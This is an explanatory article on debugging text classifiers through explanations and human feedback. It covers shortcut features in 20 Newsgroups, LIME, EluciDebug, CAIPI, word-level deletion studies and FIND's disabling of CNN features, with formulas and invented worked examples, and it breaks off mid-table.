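# Debugging text classifiers with explanations and human feedback

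## What it means to debug a text classifier through its explanations

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, toxic or acceptable, or one of twenty discussion groups. Developers usually build one from texts already labelled by people. They adjust the model's parameters so that its predictions match those labels as often as possible, then test it on labelled texts kept out of training. A model can pass this test for bad reasons. If a frequent author's name happens to go with one label, the model can use the name to predict the label, and this also works on the test texts because they come from the same authors. Explanation-based debugging is a family of methods for finding and fixing such faults. People look at an explanation of what the classifier relies on and give feedback, which developers use to change the model.

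### Shortcuts in the 20 Newsgroups data

Much of the early work used 20 Newsgroups, a dataset of about 18,000 posts from Usenet, a network of discussion forums older than the web. The task is to name which of twenty groups a post came from, such as alt.atheism, sci.space or rec.sport.hockey. The training posts all predate the test posts.

Classifiers can identify a post's newsgroup from features other than its topic. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a page in the manual of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, lists several. Headers such as "NNTP-Posting-Host", university affiliations, and the word "article", which appears in the line that introduces a quoted post, are more common in some groups than in others. Names and e-mail addresses of people who were active at the time also reveal the group. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*,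 add that some punctuation marks are more frequent in one group because of its contributors' writing habits.

scikit-learn also gives a rough idea of how much these clues are worth. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that combines a separate probability for each word, reached a macro F1 of 0.88 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on four of the groups. With headers, signatures and quotations stripped from the test posts, the same classifier scored 0.77, and stripping the training posts as well left it at 0.77. Some of that drop may be a loss of real evidence, since quoted passages also contain words about the topic.

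Patterns like these, called shortcuts or spurious cues, predict the label in the training data but are not a reason for it. Standard training does not separate shortcuts from real reasons, because it minimizes the average error, and a poster's name can reduce that error as much as the word "atheists" does.

A model may not use every shortcut in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows this with MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In this dataset, the odds of a "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high for pairs with the word "never" as for pairs without it. To test whether a trained model uses such a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit the pattern out of the text while keeping the meaning, then measured how much the trained model's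 prediction changed. BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, used some contradiction cues that its close relative RoBERTa did not, although both had the same training data. Finding the shortcuts a model uses therefore requires examining the model as well as counting words in the corpus.

### One name, one wrong label

A linear bag-of-words classifier is the easiest model to inspect. It ignores word order, counts each word, multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds the results. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* trains one on four newsgroups with the headers and signatures left in, and ranks the words by weight times average frequency. The top word for alt.atheism is "keith", ahead of "god" and "atheists", and "caltech" is fifth. "Keith" and "caltech" come from the e-mail address of one frequent poster, which other people's replies kept quoting.

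A miniature version with two labels, "atheism" and "religion", shows what this does to a single post. The weights here are invented. The score is

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant, here zero. A positive score means "atheism" and a negative one "religion". Suppose that someone in the religion group replies to Keith about Christian morality:

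| Word | Count | Weight | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| keith | 2 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| god | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| morality | 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| christian | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.5** |

The classifier labels the post "atheism", and the last column shows why. An attribution score is a number for how much one input word contributed to a prediction, according to a given method. In a linear model, the score is $w_i x_i$ and is exact. Deleting "keith" lowers the total by 2.2, to −1.7, and flips the label to "religion". If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, the probability of "atheism" drops from 0.62 to 0.15. In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so a prediction can't be divided cleanly into contributions from each word, and attribution methods give estimates that may be wrong.

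An explanation exposes a fault in the classifier when it is both faithful and implausible. The table is faithful because it reflects what the model relies on, and implausible because no reader would accept a first name as evidence of atheism. An explanation method that highlighted "god" instead would look more sensible but would hide the problem.

### The debugging loop

Deleting "keith" from one post corrects that prediction but leaves the word's weight in the model, so the next reply to Keith will be misclassified too. Debugging has to fix the learned association. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use "bug" in this sense, following Adebayo and colleagues (2020), who define it as "contamination in the learning and/or prediction pipeline" that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. Other researchers have reserved the word for programming mistakes or for especially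 damaging test errors. Under the broader definition, the "keith" classifier has a bug even on the posts it classifies correctly.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni define explanation-based human debugging as a process in which people see explanations of a trained model and give feedback, which is used to remove the model's bugs or at least reduce their harm. Some researchers also count merely finding the cause of an error as debugging, which this definition excludes. Developers show people explanations, collect their feedback and update the model, once or over several rounds. The people who give feedback may be the developers themselves, domain experts (such as doctors, for a classifier of medical records) or end users after release.

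**Explaining.** The table above is a local explanation because it explains one prediction. scikit-learn's ranking of words for the whole class is a global one. Local explanations show detail, but someone has to read many of them, so researchers have tried explaining only some predictions, such as the wrong ones. Global explanations are quicker to inspect but can miss rare or subtle faults. An explanation could also cover a group of predictions, such as all the false positives for one class, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no debugging study that had tried this.

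Linear models and naive Bayes can be explained directly by their parameters, which are readable. Other models need a post-hoc method, which either probes the trained model from outside or traces its computations. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes words from the input and measures how the output changes, while layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network to the words. An explanation can also be a rule, or the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

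**Collecting feedback.** What people can say in response depends largely on what they see. The main forms, applied to the "keith" classifier, would look like this:

| Form of feedback | What the person does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Confirms or corrects a predicted label or a training label | Marks the post as "religion" |
| Words | Says which highlighted words are relevant | Strikes out "keith" |
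| Word weights | Sets how much a word should count | Lowers the bar for "keith" to zero |
| Hidden features | Judges a unit inside the model, computed from the text | Rejects a unit that responds to posters' names |
| Rules | Accepts or rejects a general rule about the model's behaviour | Agrees that swapping one name for another should not change the label |
| Reasoning | Writes out how one should think about the case | "If a word is a person's name, lower its attribution score" |

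A corrected label carries the least information. It shows that the post belongs under "religion" but not what misled the classifier, and if hundreds of atheism posts contain "keith", one correction will hardly change that word's weight. Reasoning carries the most information but takes more skill to write.

**Updating.** Developers can act on the feedback by changing the parameters, the training data or the training process.

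Users can edit the parameters of a transparent model directly. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a system by Kulesza and colleagues (2015) in which users changed a naive Bayes model by adjusting a bar chart of word importance. Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) instead raised a word's weight by 20% for the class that a user said it supported and lowered it by 20% for the opposite class. This worked, although it is unclear why 20% should be the right amount. Such edits take effect immediately, without retraining, but they apply to every text that contains the word, including texts the user never saw.

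Changing the training data works with any model. Developers can delete "keith" from all the posts, correct wrong labels, or add examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong class, and then retrain the model.

They can also leave the texts unchanged and change how the model is trained. They may disable the hidden features that people rejected and retrain the rest of the model. They may also use a method called explanation regularization, which adds a term to the training loss that pushes attribution scores toward what people consider right.

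In the small example, setting the weight of "keith" to zero leaves every other weight unchanged. Deleting the word and retraining refits all the weights, and "caltech", which comes from the same person's address, will probably gain some of the weight that "keith" lost. This is one reason to run the loop more than once. However, repeated corrections can make the model worse overall even when each one improves an individual prediction, a risk that Wu and colleagues (2019) called local decision pitfalls.

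### The studies up to 2021, and classifiers now

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found 15 studies, published from 2009 to 2021, that used explanations and feedback to repair a language-processing model. Thirteen of them dealt with classifying single texts. The rest of the work was on question answering and natural language inference, the sentence-pair task of MultiNLI. Five studies used 20 Newsgroups, and all 15 used only English data. Ten tested naive Bayes, logistic regression or support vector machines, which all predate deep learning. Only two tested pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa. In four studies, the researchers simulated all the feedback, for example by flipping 10% of the training labels and then supplying the true ones when the explanations pointed to suspicious examples. Simulation costs less than recruiting people, but it doesn't reproduce their boredom or their mistakes.

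The survey repeats a fair complaint from a tutorial by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2020) that the bugs studied in this work were often too easy. A developer who suspects the headers in 20 Newsgroups can strip them with one scikit-learn setting, without volunteers reading explanations. But this fix leaves other faults in place. After scikit-learn strips the metadata, the five strongest words for alt.atheism are "don", "people", "say", "religion" and "post". Only "religion" has much to do with atheism ("don" is presumably the front half of "don't"). A preprocessing rule for that kind of fault is hard to write, but a person looking at the list would spot the fault immediately. It is less clear that the person could repair it, since removing the other four words might leave the classifier with little useful evidence.

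In 2026, developers classify text by fine-tuning a pretrained model on labelled texts, prompting a large language model, or using a typed decision model, which needs no training and returns a probability for each answer to a question. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested one such decision model on published evaluations using only a prompt. It matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, but fine-tuning remained the most accurate option. Users of a model behind a commercial interface cannot edit its weights or clean its training set, though they can rewrite the question or fit a small model on top of the answers. The updates from the early studies therefore apply mainly to classifiers that people train themselves.

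### Measuring a repair

Accuracy, the share of test texts labeled correctly, is a poor measure of whether debugging worked. If the test data contain the shortcut, removing it from the model can make the classifier better at its real task but lower its accuracy, as in the fall from 0.88 to 0.77 above.

Macro F1 corrects for a different weakness, the dominance of large classes. For each class $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of texts given that label that deserve it, and recall $R_c$ is the share of texts deserving it that receive it. Then

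$$F1_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} F1_c$$

for $K$ classes. If 90 of 100 comments are harmless, a classifier that calls everything harmless has 90% accuracy and a macro F1 of only 0.47. But macro F1 rewards shortcuts just as accuracy does when the test texts share them.

Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from another source or domain, such as reviews of a different type of product. A shortcut that depended on the original source should stop working on such data. A low score can also have other causes, such as unfamiliar vocabulary, so comparing the scores before and after a repair is more informative than looking at one score alone.

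Where the shortcut is known, one can test for it directly. Worst-group accuracy divides the test set into groups by label $y$ and by the presence or absence of the shortcut $a$, and reports the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{wg}} = \min_{(y,a)} \text{Acc}(y,a)$$

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, describes worst-group accuracy as the most common measure of robustness to them. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) show how far it can fall below average accuracy. They split MultiNLI's sentence pairs into six groups, one for each combination of the three labels with the presence or absence of negation words such as "never" and "nothing". A BERT model with standard training classified 82.5% of the test pairs correctly on average, but 65.7% in its worst group. The smallest group,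 pairs that contain a negation word but whose second sentence follows from the first, had only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so a model can fail on such pairs with almost no effect on its average accuracy.

For toxicity classifiers the suspected shortcuts are often identity words, that is, words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, proposed two measures for them. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags as toxic, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic comments that it lets through. With $T$ as a list of identity words, and $\text{FPR}_t$ and $\text{FNR}_t$ as the rates among comments containing the word $t$, the false positive and false negative equality differences are

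$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t \in T} |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|, \qquad \text{FNED} = \sum_{t \in T} |\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_t|$$

Suppose a classifier flags 20% of all harmless comments, 40% of those containing one word, and 10% of those containing each of two other words. Its FPED is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, where zero is ideal. Because the formula is a sum, longer word lists tend to give larger values, and results from different lists are not comparable. The rates also depend on the score above which a comment counts as toxic. Dixon and colleagues set that threshold for each model where its two error rates on general comments were equal. A classifier that flags every comment has an FPED and an FNED of zero, so neither figure means much without an accuracy or F1 score.

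## Removing misleading words from newsgroup classifiers

In the oldest form of explanation-based debugging, people look at the words a simple classifier relies on, then delete, add or reweight individual words. Researchers tried this on e-mail before they turned to newsgroup posts.

### What e-mail users wanted to change

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) first studied what feedback people would give if nothing restricted them. They had two algorithms sort 122 messages from an Enron employee's mailbox into four folders. Thirteen students with no computer science background then wrote corrections on printouts of the messages, each of which came with an explanation of the sorting.

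Of the 331 suggestions the students made, 53% were about which words to use and another 12% were about how much a word should count. A bag-of-words model can't represent some of the others, such as the remark that a message from the company's chairman belongs under company news. The students overruled the algorithms on 28% of the messages and were wrong in about a fifth of those cases.

Stumpf and her co-workers then used the word suggestions in a naive Bayes classifier in two ways. The first treated them as constraints, removing from the model any word that a student had struck out and requiring any word that a student had promoted to count in favour of the chosen folder. The second, user co-training, collected each student's words into a list for each folder, used the lists and the classifier's confidence to label ten more messages from the unsorted mail, and retrained the classifier with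 those messages included.

On 371 test messages from two of the folders, naive Bayes with only the students' corrected labels averaged 64% accuracy. Adding the word suggestions as constraints lowered the average to 59%, while user co-training raised it to 77%. That is only slightly better than the 76% a program would have scored by putting every message in the "Personal" folder, where 283 of the 371 belonged.

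The constraints failed partly because students often proposed words that the classifier already used, such as "enron" for the company news folder. Some students proposed too few words to make a difference, and some constraints forced the model's parameters to worse values.

### Explanatory debugging

In the e-mail study, the students never saw how their suggestions affected the classifier. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built a system that showed users these effects immediately, which they describe in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. In explanatory debugging, the program explains its prediction, and the user changes the model by correcting the explanation.

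Kulesza and colleagues group their principles under explainability and correctability. For explainability, an explanation should be sound (everything in it is true of the model) and complete (it leaves out nothing important) without overwhelming the user. For correctability, users should be able to act on the explanation directly, undo any change and see the effect of even small changes, and the system should always apply their feedback. A complete explanation is hard to keep short when a classifier uses thousands of words, so they chose a naive Bayes classifier that started with only ten.

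Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an e-mail program. Next to each message was a word cloud of the evidence for its predicted folder, and below it a bar chart of every word in the model. Users could add or remove words and drag the bars up or down. Naive Bayes estimates how likely word $w$ is in class $c$ as

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

where $F_{wc}$ counts the word's occurrences in the training messages of that class, and the sums run over all words $x$. The term $p_{wc}$ is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, that keeps the probability of an unseen word above zero. Dragging a bar up increases $p_{wc}$. Suppose "stanley" occurs twice in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones. With $p_{wc} = 1$ for both classes and equal denominators, the word is three times as likely under hockey. If the user raises the hockey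 value to 4, the ratio becomes about six to one. EluciDebug rescales $p_{wc}$ as the user labels more messages, since real occurrences would otherwise drown out the correction.

In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that separated hockey posts from baseball posts in the 20 Newsgroups dataset. The classifier started with five labelled posts from each group and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants used the full system, and the 37 in the control group used a version without explanations, in which they could only label posts.

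| Average per participant | Full system | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the small set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words in the labelled posts | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Participants with the full system removed most of the ten initial words and added about 34 others. Their classifiers were better than the control group's as long as the model used a small vocabulary. But when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled posts, the control group's did much better because they had many more labels. Telling a classifier which words to use seems to be a good substitute for labels only when labels are scarce, which they aren't if people can produce 182 in half an hour.

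The gain in understanding is harder to interpret because only the full-system group could see a chart of the classifier's words during the test. Participants had to explain how a classifier would sort twelve short messages. The full-system group scored 5.4 points higher than the control group, but some of that difference may come from reading the chart. Most of it came from words with no obvious link to the topic, on which the full-system group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the control group 2.8. Neither group understood that the number of messages in a folder also affects the prediction, and they scored 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8 on that part.

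This experiment also did not test whether people can remove shortcuts. All the posts came from the same two newsgroups, so a word that helped classify posts only in those newsgroups would still have raised the score.

### How LIME finds the words

EluciDebug could display its model's word probabilities because naive Bayes has them. Many classifiers have nothing so readable inside. One is the support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, which classifies a text by its similarity to stored training examples. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, gets word scores from such a model by running it on damaged copies of one text:

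1. Make many copies of the text and delete a random set of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Pick at most $K$ words and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of those words. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

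The linear model $g$ minimizes the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $z$ is a copy with some words deleted, and $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for that copy. The vector $z'$ has a 1 for each word still present and a 0 for each deleted one, $D$ is a distance between texts, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME chooses the $K$ words using the lasso, a form of regression that drives most coefficients to zero.

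The invented reply to Keith from the previous section can serve as an example. Its classifier gave "atheism" a probability of 0.62. Suppose LIME varies only two of the words:

| Copy | "keith" | "christian" | Probability of "atheism" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | present | present | 0.622 |
| 1 | deleted | present | 0.154 |
| 2 | present | deleted | 0.846 |
| 3 | deleted | deleted | 0.378 |

A linear model fits these four values with a coefficient of +0.47 for "keith" and −0.22 for "christian". LIME has shown that the name drives the prediction without using the classifier's weights. With more words and a more complex classifier, the fit is only approximate, and LIME needs thousands of copies.

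To check whether the scores are faithful, Ribeiro and his co-authors trained small classifiers that used at most ten words for any review. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average. The test favoured LIME because the models were simple. If a classifier's output changes in a strongly nonlinear way even among close copies of a text, no linear model will describe it well. Scores for the presence of single words also can't show that a model relies on word order.

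### Three rounds of deletions

The best-known use of LIME for debugging was on a support vector machine that separated Christianity posts from atheism posts in 20 Newsgroups. The classifier labeled 94.0% of the test posts correctly, but LIME's explanations included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism class.

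To see how the classifier would do without such clues, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects, which they called the religion dataset. The classifier's accuracy on these pages was 57.3%, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words from the training data by hand. It did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing between the two by test accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

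The researchers then gave the worse classifier to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Ten workers each saw ten posts, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each worker's marked words and retrained the classifier, which produced ten new classifiers. Five workers then inspected each of these, producing 50 more, and a third round produced 250. The workers were not machine-learning experts and did not know about the religion dataset.

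Accuracy on the web pages started at 57.3% and improved on average with every round. Ribeiro and his co-authors show the later averages only in a graph. A sequence of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and removed about 200 words. At least half of the workers had chosen 174 of those words.

Workers deleted more words (200 against 157) and ended up with better classifiers when a procedure called submodular pick selected the posts they saw than when the posts were random. Submodular pick gives each word an importance based on its scores across all the explained posts, then repeatedly adds the post whose explanation contributes the most total importance from words not yet covered.

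This is good evidence that non-experts can repair a classifier. The test data came from outside the newsgroups, so the workers could not have improved the score by fitting quirks of the original posts. The result is weaker evidence for LIME, because no group of workers deleted words from a plain list of, say, the most class-specific words in the corpus. Such a list might have exposed "Posting" just as well.

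### Turning a deletion into training examples

Deleting a word from the whole corpus is a blunt response to a complaint about one post. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) proposed CAIPI, a method that turns the complaint into new training data. In each round, CAIPI selects an unlabelled text that should be informative for the model, and shows a person the predicted label and a LIME explanation. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation contains an irrelevant word, the person marks the word, and CAIPI adds copies of the text with that word changed and the same label.

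An invented case shows the idea. The model assigns this post to "atheism", and the user agrees but strikes out the name:

| Text | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Keith thinks atheists can be moral | atheism | Original post |
| thinks atheists can be moral | atheism | Copy with the word removed |
| Susan thinks atheists can be moral | atheism | Copy with the word replaced |

The copies train the model not to base the label on the word "Keith". The method changes only the data, so it works with any classifier and any way of producing word scores.

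CAIPI's copies can reduce the model's reliance on a misleading word, but they don't remove the word's association with a class. If "keith" occurs only in atheism posts, that remains true after CAIPI adds the copies. In logistic regression, each training post changes the weights of its words in proportion to the remaining error on that post. The copies increase the weights of "atheists" and "moral", which reduces the error on the original post, so "keith" receives less weight. A few copies may not bring that weight close to zero. A religion post that mentions Keith would reduce the weight directly, but CAIPI does not create one.

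Teso and Kersting found that correcting explanations as well as labels improved both the predictions and the explanations. The text experiments used logistic regression, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note in their survey that the feedback was simulated. A simulated user always knows which words are irrelevant, unlike the students in the Enron study. Later work on CAIPI includes Slany's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, which generalizes the algorithm.

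### Teaching a second classifier to spot bad words

LIME's workers and CAIPI's simulated user could reject only the words they were shown. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) tried to extend a limited number of human judgements to the rest of the vocabulary. Two annotators labelled a classifier's high-weight words as genuine or spurious. A word was genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. For positive film reviews, "enjoyable" is genuine and "spielberg" is spurious. The annotators agreed on 96% of the words.

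To train a second classifier that makes the same distinction, Wang and Culotta needed a numerical description of each word. They borrowed the idea of matching from causal inference. For each sentence $s$ that contains a word $w$, they removed the word and searched for the sentence $s^*$ with the most similar context but a different word in that place. With labels of +1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of the word over its $N$ sentences is

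$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \,:\, w \in s} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

For instance, a positive sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive one with "under the direction of kevin". The difference was 0, which suggests the name has no effect. A positive sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one with "rare" in place of "refreshing", for a difference of 2.

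A small corpus often has no close matches, so this estimate is unreliable on its own. The second classifier therefore also used the similarity of the matched contexts and the word's weight in the original model.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of reviews and two sets of toxic and harmless messages. With 200 to 300 labelled words, it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.66 to 0.82. This is the probability that it ranks a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. It also transferred to a new dataset without much loss, so a developer might not have to label words again for each task. Deleting words in order of suspicion could raise accuracy on sentences where a spurious word suggests the wrong label, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg. But when the area under the curve is close to 0.66, many of the deleted words will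 be genuine.

### What deletion leaves behind

A shortcut rarely consists of one word, so deleting a single word may achieve little. Suppose "keith" and "caltech" always occur together, once each, and training penalizes the sum of squared weights, as is common. Only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. If that sum is 1.0, the penalty is smallest when each word has a weight of 0.5, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If someone deletes "keith", "caltech" needs a weight of 1.0 to produce the same predictions, and the penalty rises to 1.0. The higher penalty will keep the new weight somewhat below 1.0, but most of the shortcut's effect will remain. This is presumably why the Mechanical Turk workers needed several rounds and about 200 deletions.

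Deleting a word can also remove good evidence. Ribeiro and his co-authors list "Host" among the words with no connection to Christianity or atheism. That is true in a message header, but in a Christian discussion the host can be the bread of communion, so a single label of "spurious" or "genuine" will be wrong in one of the two contexts. People can also mistake useful words for misleading ones. Qu, Arguello and Wang point out that "problems" predicts a positive opinion in product reviews, probably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. A user who deleted the word would discard useful evidence. Later methods try to get around the limits of deletion by disabling a hidden feature that responds to many related words, or by keeping the word in the text and penalizing its attribution score.

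Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested whether sensible-looking decisions about single words together produce a better model in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*. They recruited 25 people with machine-learning experience and gave each a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on 400 film reviews. Participants judged 56 of its most informative words and phrases, one at a time. For each, they saw ten short excerpts and the model's F1 scores with and without it on a development set of 100 reviews. If they called a word or phrase irrelevant, the system deleted it and retrained the model immediately.

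Participants deleted 28 words on average. The F1 score on the development set rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but on 2,500 other reviews it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a drop that was not statistically significant. It is fair to conclude that the deletions, which took 17 minutes on average, did not improve the classifier. The improvement participants saw on the screen was overfitting to 100 reviews. Wu and colleagues add that EluciDebug had no separate development set, which casts some doubt on its scores too.

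They also ran 97,200 simulations with different datasets, algorithms and ways of choosing words. Editing the words helped a little when the training and development sets together had 500 texts, and hurt when they had 5,000. This fits the result of Kulesza and colleagues, whose participants started with ten labelled posts and benefited from giving word feedback until the control group caught up by labelling more posts.

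It is harder to reconcile with the success of the Mechanical Turk workers, who also deleted words one by one. The difference probably comes from the test data. Wu and her co-authors drew their training and test reviews from the same source, so a shortcut word that helped in training also helped in testing, and deleting it could only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, apart from chance effects. The Mechanical Turk workers' classifiers were tested on web pages, where header words and posters' names were useless. Even the researchers' hand-cleaned classifier, which gained 11.7 points on those pages, lost 5.4 points on the newsgroup posts. A developer who deletes words while checking the score on data from the original source may therefore undo the deletions that would help elsewhere.

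## FIND: disabling hidden features of a convolutional classifier

Deleting words is slow when a shortcut consists of many words, such as the names of everyone who often posted in one newsgroup. A single hidden feature in a neural network may respond to many of those names at once. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) proposed *FIND* (Feature Investigation and Disabling), in which people inspect hidden features and switch off those that are irrelevant or harmful to the task. They tested it mainly on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then a popular kind of text classifier.

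### Thirty features and an output layer

FIND divides a classifier into two parts. The feature extractor turns a text into a list of $d$ numbers, $f = (f_1, \dots, f_d)$. The output layer then computes a probability for each class:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wf + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has a row for each class and a column for each feature, and $b$ holds a constant for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the class scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. The output layer is therefore a linear classifier like the one that relied on "keith", with hidden features in place of word counts. A person can read its weights just as easily, but can't use them without knowing what each feature responds to.

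In a CNN, the features come from filters. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, set out the computation. The network replaces each word with a vector, and each filter slides over the text a few words at a time. At position $i$, the filter multiplies its weights $v_j$ by the vectors $u_i$ of the words there and adds up the results. Max-pooling then keeps only the highest score in the whole text, and negative values become zero:

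$$f_j = \max\bigl(0,\ \max_i\,(u_i \cdot v_j + c_j)\bigr)$$

Here $c_j$ is a constant for the filter. The CNNs in FIND had ten filters spanning two words, ten spanning three and ten spanning four, which gives 30 features. Each word vector had 300 numbers and stayed fixed during training. The filters had 27,030 trainable parameters, but the output layer of a two-class model had only 62 (60 weights and two constants).

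Max-pooling keeps only one position, so each feature's value depends on a single phrase of two to four words. This makes the features unusually easy to explain.

### From a feature to a word cloud

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find the words that contribute to a feature. Bach, Binder and colleagues developed LRP for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP passes the value of one neuron backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that produced it.

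Suppose neuron $k$ receives input from $n$ neurons with values $x_j$, through weights $w_{jk}$, and has a constant $b_k$. The contribution of neuron $j$ is

$$z_{jk} = x_j w_{jk} + \frac{b_k}{n}$$

If neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$, then neuron $j$ receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the division stable when the contributions nearly cancel. A neuron that feeds several others receives a share of relevance from each, and its relevance is the sum of these shares. At a max-pooling layer, the position with the maximum value receives all the relevance. A word's attribution score is the sum of the relevance of the 300 numbers in its vector.

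Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but this doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that preserves the total but assigns every input the same sign as the prediction, including inputs that counted against it. The rule above avoids this problem, but experiments are needed to test whether its scores are faithful.

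Arras, Horn and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), when they first applied LRP to text. Their CNN correctly classified 80.2% of the 20 Newsgroups test posts. When they deleted words from correctly classified posts, starting with the highest LRP scores, accuracy fell faster than when they deleted words at random or ranked them by the gradient (how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a word's vector). In misclassified posts, deleting the words with the lowest scores raised accuracy. This is good evidence that the scores reflect what the network relies on. However, Arras and colleagues deleted a word by setting its vector to zero, and a network may behave oddly on such inputs because it never trained on them.

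FIND starts LRP's backward pass at a hidden feature instead of the output. In an invented example, a two-word filter scores highest on "keith writes" in a post. If "keith" contributes 1.5, "writes" contributes 0.6 and the filter's constant is −0.1, the feature has a value of 2.0. LRP splits the constant equally between the two words, so "keith" gets 1.45, "writes" gets 0.55, and every other word in the post gets zero.

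FIND repeats this for every training text and collects the phrases in a word cloud, where a larger font means a higher feature value. For these CNNs, LRP recovers only the phrase that max-pooling selected, so a developer could build the same clouds without LRP. It is more useful for networks in which a feature depends on the whole text.

### Switching a feature off

In the debugging experiments, ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the class that each feature's word cloud was relevant to, or answered that it could be either. A model with 30 features therefore received 300 answers. FIND compares the majority's answer with the feature's column in $W$. In a two-class model, a feature supports the class for which it has the larger weight. If the majority didn't choose that class, FIND disables the feature.

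This catches irrelevant features, such as one that responds to names, and relevant features that the output layer uses for the wrong class. In a sentiment classifier, for instance, a feature whose word cloud contains "love my" and "loves his" should not count towards a negative label.

To disable features, FIND multiplies the output weights by a mask $Q$ of the same size:

$$p = \text{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q)f + b\bigr)$$

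The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight is multiplied by the number in the same position of the mask $Q$. The mask starts as all ones, and disabling feature $i$ sets column $i$ to zero.

An invented classifier with three features shows the effect on another Christian's reply to Keith:

| Feature responds to | Value | Atheism weight | Christianity weight | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
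| Posters' names | 2.0 | +0.9 | −0.9 | Either |
| Phrases about atheists | 0.5 | +0.8 | −0.8 | Atheism |
| Phrases about Christ | 1.0 | −0.7 | +0.7 | Christianity |

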